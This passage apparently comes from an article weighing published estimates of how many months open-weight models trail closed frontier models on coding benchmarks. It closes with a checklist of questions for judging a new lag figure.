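None of these results directly gives a gap of 8 to 12 months. The closest published figure is 8 to 10 months, in *How far behind are open models?*, but that figure covers private tests in general, not only coding.

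Naam's number is the same as Epoch AI's estimate of 29 May, which covers all the skills in the index. If Naam used that estimate, the number measures the gap across all those skills rather than in coding alone, and it depends on counting statistical ties as matches. The strict version of the estimate is six months, only two months less than Mollick's lower figure.

Some of the remaining disagreement could come from measuring the lag at different times. Kimi K2.6 was 4.8 months behind Opus 4.5 when it came out in April, but by mid-June Opus 4.5 was 6.7 months old. Someone comparing the models available in early June would estimate a longer lag than someone measuring it at release.

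The gap may also differ between tests and daily work. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?* had used both Opus 4.6 and a small open-weight Qwen model, and found frontier models clearly better when nobody checks the code. The reader thought an open model at the level of Sonnet 4.5 could be good enough for an experienced developer who supervises the work closely. If Mollick meant long, unsupervised work and Naam meant average test scores, both could be roughly right. For coding benchmarks alone, 8 to 12 months looks too long, while four months is within the range of the results but too short for PortBench.

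### What to ask about a new figure

- Which closed model does the estimate count from, and when did that model come out?
- Is the open-weight model level with that closed model, clearly better, or only close enough to count as a tie?
- Which tests does it use, how many of them are private, and would the lag change much without the two or three largest gaps?
- Does the count end at the announcement, at the release of the weights or on the day of the analysis?
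- If the figure is an average, which period does it cover, and how many strong open-weight models came out in that time?
- Which leading models have no score?
- Who ran the open-weight model, and with what software, effort setting and token budget?
- Does the closed side include models that the public cannot use?
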